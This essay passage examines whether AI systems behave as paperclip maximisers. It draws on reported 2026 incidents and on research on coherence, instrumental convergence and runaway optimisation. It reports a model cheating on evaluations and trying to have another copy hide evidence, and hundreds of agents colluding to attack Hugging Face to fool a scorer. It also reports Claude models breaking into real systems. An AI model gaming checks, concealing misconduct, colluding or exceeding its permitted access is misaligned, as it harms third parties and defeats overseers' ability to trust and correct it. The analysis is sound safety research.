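A year later, in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, but the model cheated often enough to spoil the measurement. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

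METR reports a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it also published results with those attempts counted differently.

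| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the four cheats. Depending on the rule, the same ten attempts therefore put the model's time horizon below, above or exactly at 20 hours.

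METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The lowest counts every cheat as a failure, although the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. The highest credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Concealment is better evidence of understanding than cheating alone, since a model might exploit a bug without realising that the testers would mind. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Hiding evidence makes little sense unless the model expects somebody to object to what it did.

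The model's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR. METR reasons that if OpenAI can detect this behaviour, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

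### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The best evidence about the agents' motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

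OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and about 700 went on to join the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's first account as a break-in to steal the solutions. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes the search for solutions among the agents' reasons, but the most common reason was to trick or tamper with the scorer.

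These agents understood what people would want. According to METR, they realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined it because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

However, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer illegitimately. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, and METR believes that simply submitting those answers would have worked. Instead, much of their later effort went into getting past the nonexistent check.

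The consistency objection treats a good grasp of people, language and context as a single ability that comes with power. These agents had considerable technical skill and knew that what they were doing was wrong, but held a false belief about the thing they cared most about. A machine can evidently understand some parts of its situation well and be badly mistaken about others.

The episode also suggests a problem with Barnett's value function, because the agents expected a language model to judge their conduct and tried to fool it. The function would be safer if a machine consulted it for advice it aimed to follow than if the machine aimed only to get its approval.

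A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one described such help as altruistic. But another abandoned a risky experiment because it might have made the agent fail its own task. The agents may have learned habits of teamwork from human writing, or come to treat beating the scorer as a common cause. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show which explanation is right.

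Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tried to alter the records of their own actions, they were usually trying to mislead the automatic scorer. This is less sinister than a treacherous turn, although false records could mislead people too. The evidence is limited because METR had so much material that it left most of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced it.

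### What Claude took to be a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for anything similar. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target as an exercise. The models were told that everything was a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look.

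At first, all three models mistook the real systems they encountered for parts of the exercise. Their responses differed when there were signs that the targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

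Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the digital certificates securing its connections and took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. The certificates and the date were both genuine. When real systems began to run its code, it assumed they were scripted too.

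The third, an internal research model, noticed late in its run that the machine it had broken into had no connection to the exercise. It concluded without prompting that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 looks like the machine that critics of the paperclip story call impossible. It was skilled enough to harm real organisations, yet it thought the actual date was part of a staged environment. It misjudged the situation it was in, but it understood what people wanted, because it correctly stated what they would object to.

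Mythos 5's false belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain its behaviour. Suppose a model assigns 10 points to retrieving the text and −1,000 to attacking a real organisation. If it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, its expected score for continuing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so it should still stop. A model that gave real victims this much weight would need much better evidence than an unfamiliar certificate before continuing. Mythos 5 must have either been extremely confident or given fairly little weight to the harm it would cause if it was wrong. Anthropic says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

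The mistaken conclusion is also suspicious because it let the model carry on. An honestly confused model should sometimes make the opposite mistake, taking a simulation for the real world and stopping unnecessarily. Anthropic's search can't show how often that happens, because it was designed to find break-ins.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. It noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic later published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. The website noze argues in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that the assessment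 contradicts the July explanation, in which a faulty setup had misled the models. That explanation had always fitted Opus 4.7 poorly, because the model continued after recognising that its target was real.

### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

A model might commit the same break-in because it takes instructions literally, because it misreads the setting, or because training gave it a drive to score well. A different change should stop the behaviour in each case.

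| Explanation | What should stop the behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the letter of its instructions | Adding the missing rule | o3 often cheated although the instructions forbade it |
| The model misreads its setting | Learning that the target is real | Anthropic's research model stopped, but Opus 4.7 continued |
| The model wants to pass | Making sure that breaking the rules can't help it pass | OpenAI's agents, expecting a check on cheating, tried to defeat it |

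Literal-mindedness may still explain part of the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in scope. But a model that follows a rule once somebody has written it down is much easier to manage than a paperclip maximiser, whose makers would have to foresee every rule they needed.

The drive to pass fits the cheating best, and developers could easily create one by accident. They often train models on tasks that a program can mark, and a program that checks only the result will reward cheating it doesn't detect. The Hugging Face agents took great care over the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may also have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning, but METR isn't sure.

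Such a drive is a kind of evaluator, and it differs from what the developers wanted, as in the wrong-goal story. But nobody has shown that it is a final goal. It might be a habit that appears only in tests, and wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting as much of something as possible. Experiments on whether language models maximise give more direct evidence on this. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and to investigate which motives drove the worst of them and how training produced those motives.

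### Harmful, but not unstoppable

None of these systems was nearly as powerful as the machine in the paperclip story. The Claude models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Mythos 5 released its harmful code through a service that automatically removed it after about an hour. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, although OpenAI reports that agents kept compromising parts of its own infrastructure afterwards. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, which is one way a system might become much more powerful.

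These limits may not last. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

The incidents therefore support the defenders' claim that a system can know people would object and carry on anyway, but not the claim that such a system would be unstoppable. A person could have switched off any of these models, as Tyson proposes, but somebody would first have had to notice what it was doing. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, and the company didn't start looking for such cases until July. By its first announcement, it had contacted two of the three organisations concerned, and neither had detected the break-in.

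## Do language models behave as maximisers?

The models that cheated did so knowing people would object, which is part of what the paperclip scenario requires. But a paperclip maximiser also keeps one goal through every change of circumstance and never stops looking for ways to advance it. A system could ignore its makers' wishes without any of that persistence. Some of its failures might come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal, and others from pursuing no particular goal.

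### Steady failures and erratic ones

Suppose an owner asks two machines for 100 paperclips a day. One makes about 110 nearly every day, while the other might make 93 one day and 112 the next. Both miss the target, but only the first seems to be aiming at something else.

Statisticians separate these two kinds of miss by splitting the expected squared error. Let X be a machine's output on a given day, μ its long-run average and t the target. Then X − t equals (X − μ) + (μ − t), and squaring this and averaging over many days gives

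E[(X − t)²] = (μ − t)² + E[(X − μ)²].

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the machine's average output is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much the output scatters around that average.

The two machines below have the same expected squared error, 100.

| Machine | Squared bias | Variance | Average output | Standard deviation | Squared error of a ten-day average |
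|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 | 10 | 109.5 | 3.2 | 91 |
| Erratic | 10 | 90 | 103.2 | 9.5 | 19 |

An owner who only cares about average output over ten days can tolerate the erratic machine, because most of its errors cancel out, while the steady machine's errors add up.

A large bias doesn't prove that a machine has a goal, since a faulty counter would also produce about 110 clips every day. To test for a goal, the owner could block the machine's usual way of making the extra clips. If it found another way, as the friend driving to the airport finds another route when a road is closed, that would be much better evidence.

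### The hot mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so the steady machine would score 0.1 and the erratic one 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, they apply the same idea with a formula suited to probabilities.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. The researchers generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

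Their clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

The results for model size are mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made a smaller share of erratic errors. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

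Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a paperclip maximiser. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. An erratic system can therefore do great harm without pursuing a harmful goal. But it wouldn't hide its mistakes or resist repair to protect a goal, so people could learn from its accidents if they survived the first ones.

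The study is modest evidence against the premise that advanced AI will be a coherent optimiser. It is not evidence either way on whether models are literal-minded, because scattered wrong answers follow the letter of an instruction no better than they follow its purpose.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they could assume that training and testing had roughly the same objective. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong result, a very capable model will pursue it consistently while its other errors shrink, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this exception better than the nuclear plant example does, because so many of them made the same choice. However, the agents influenced one another, so they don't count as hundreds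 of independent attempts.

### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, mainly objects that "incoherent" usually describes a muddled agent, while the study measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The measure rates it as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance, but its total error is too small for "hot mess" to be a reasonable description.

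One co-author accepted part of this criticism, saying that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure. He thinks the model with tiny errors would be in a much better position than one with the reverse, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one occasion to the next.

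His answer is reasonable for errors that show up in testing. But a machine planning a treacherous turn would try to behave well while people were measuring it, so its few visible errors might all be random, and it would then look friendly and slightly erratic. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a machine would count as a bias-dominated failure because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the machine acts on its plan, but RobertM's point is about measurements taken before then.

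RobertM also objects to how the researchers describe the effect of size, saying that in most of their experiments the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the erratic share of errors fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Neither reading supports a general rule that more capable models are less coherent.

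The finding about length has held up better, but its explanation is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves might produce it. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was answering. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

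Another reader objected that randomising is often the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, so her moves look incoherent. This objection is weaker when researchers measure results, as Hägele and colleagues mostly do by checking final answers and counting the software tests a program passes. A paperclip maximiser might take over the world by a different route in every simulation and still make about the same number of paperclips.

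*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a more practical criticism. A model may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it needed, or take everything into account and still choose badly. The essay proposes repeating an earlier warning just before the decision. If the model then behaves correctly, it had probably lost track of the warning. A second test would prompt the model to ask for more information before acting. Failures that remained after both tests would be the most likely to come from a wrong goal. The author expects forgetting to explain most errors on long tasks, but does not report running either test.

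### Following one model through its training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it is a natural place to look for early signs of maximising behaviour. If instrumental convergence applies to language models, this training might make them more likely to avoid being switched off or to gather resources.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released many versions saved during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers and then to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, a program checked its answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and rewarded the correct ones.

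The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Rate |
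|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The model showed more of this reasoning early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but by the end it showed less than before the training. Between the first and last rows of the table, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a drop at least this lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers call that result preliminary.

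The peak at step 200 is less certain than the final drop. When a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of those from step 200, compared with 88% of those from the final version. The researchers also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If later versions produced longer reasoning, more of their responses would have been cut off, which could have lowered the rate without any change in the model's tendencies.

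This study counts slightly against the optimiser premise, because it suggests that rewarding results doesn't automatically make a model seek survival and power. But staying switched on or acquiring computers wouldn't help with most of the rewarded problems, so training did little to encourage such habits. The study provides no direct evidence about training on month-long projects, where those habits might help a great deal. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that a positive score means only that the reasoning appeared in a response, not that the model has a corresponding goal. The study doesn't test literal-mindedness.

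### When a model can't leave a quantity alone

A maximiser treats more as better, while most living things have to keep quantities within limits. A person needs salt but dies from too much. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could manage tasks with such limits. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks and ran each model ten times per task, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the model received the new figures and its reward as text.

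In one task, each of the two models had to harvest food without exhausting the supply. In another, each had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down, and both models largely succeeded. Keeping two such quantities near their targets was much harder. In the last task, each model had to divide a fixed amount of effort between two goals, both with diminishing returns.

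The models often managed well at first and then began increasing one quantity excessively. In one of GPT-4o mini's runs with two targets, the second quantity was already 287 units above its target at step 28. The model began adding 10 units in a step, then 15, then 20. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target. In the task that called for balance, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a 3–7 split. From step 11 to the end, it put all ten units into the first goal at each step, finishing with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other.

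This runaway behaviour looks like a small-scale paperclip maximiser's, but it lowered the score that the model was receiving after each step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the models as biased towards unbounded maximising of a single objective, whereas a competent maximiser of the reward would have balanced the goals. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward for each goal is the square root of its total. Haiku's final totals would then be worth about 45, while an equal split of the same units would be worth almost 50.

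So the models were either pursuing something other than the reward or not pursuing anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including self-imitation, in which a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions. GPT-4o mini's amounts support this explanation, because a text predictor given 10, 15, 20 is likely to continue with 25. Yet in the same run the model was still correcting one quantity while the other was thousands of units too high, which hints that it hadn't simply collapsed. At step 99 the first quantity was six units below its target, and at step 100 the model added exactly six units to it and none to the other.

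An experimenter could test for self-imitation by editing the record so that the model's recent actions looked balanced. A model that was copying its recent actions should return to balance. One whose goal was to increase the second quantity should start increasing it again, and look for another way to do so if the usual one stopped working.

The results partly support the optimiser premise. They show that a system can accumulate one thing without limit even when its task has a natural stopping point, but not that it does so skilfully or for the sake of a goal. They count slightly against the literal-minded premise, since the instructions set targets and the models violated both their letter and their purpose. Both models were small and are now old, and some runs succeeded to the end. The paper gives examples of failures but no total scores, so it is better evidence that they happen than of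 how often. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also cite Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model tested had some runs in which it went wrong, for example by forgetting orders, and rarely recovered.

These runs also show that the hot mess measure can miss consistency within a run. Suppose a model stays on target in eight runs out of ten and overshoots by 1,000 in the other two. Its average overshoot is 200, so its squared bias is 40,000, while its expected squared error is 200,000. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.8, and the model counts as mostly erratic, even though it kept making the same mistake within each bad run. One of the hot mess study's authors acknowledged that they hadn't studied this kind of consistency. Such consistency matters for safety because people would have to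 deal with a particular run, not the average of ten.

### Machines that are only partly goal-directed

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that a system can be useful and clearly directed at some result without being a maximiser. A true utility maximiser judges every possible action by the same standard and takes any opportunity whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. No physical system can do that much calculation, so Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that merely pushes towards a goal, including people.

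Grace describes a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. A machine near the far end of the range rebuilds the house, pays for research and runs a mining empire, all to control the room's temperature. Only machines towards that end behave like the paperclip maximiser. She also imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably but never find a strange new way to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded.

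Some theorists expect agents to become more coherent on their own, because inconsistent preferences can leave them worse off. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to change its preferences. Grace agrees that there is some such pressure, but doubts that it is enough to produce a maximiser. An agent that revises one preference at a time may just move the inconsistency somewhere else.

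She also doubts that customers want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage when their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose less goal-directed systems. However, she notes that buyers will probably choose systems that are more goal-directed than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

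*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* gives the main reply, arguing that today's language models are restrained from seeking power because they still largely imitate the kinds of text they learned from. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, it argues, would weaken this restraint by rewarding whatever produces the result. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that the industry openly wants models to stay coherent for longer and measures its progress by how long they do.

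Coherence helps a model complete long tasks. If a model has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. To finish a long task, a model therefore has to notice when it has gone wrong and return to its aim. Even METR's lowest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours. A model that drifted as GPT-4o mini did in the balancing tasks could hardly have reached that time horizon.

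This reply is convincing about persistence within a task, but it doesn't establish the whole optimiser premise. A builder can work for a year to finish a house, overcoming many obstacles, without wanting to fill the world with houses. Grace similarly imagines AIs that plan well for a supermarket chain's profits but never consider manipulating everybody's brains to increase them. Training on long tasks would make such an AI better at getting round obstacles, including rules that its developers forgot to enforce. It might also make the AI care about what happens after the task ends, depending on what the training rewards, but none of these experiments tests that.

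An AI also does not have to be single-minded to be dangerous. In a survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran before the hot mess study, people tended to rate more intelligent creatures, machines and organisations as less coherent. One reader of RobertM's post accepts that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but asks which a young civilisation of orcas should prefer as a neighbour. Humans have endangered many species while pursuing thousands of separate projects, few of which had anything to do with those species.
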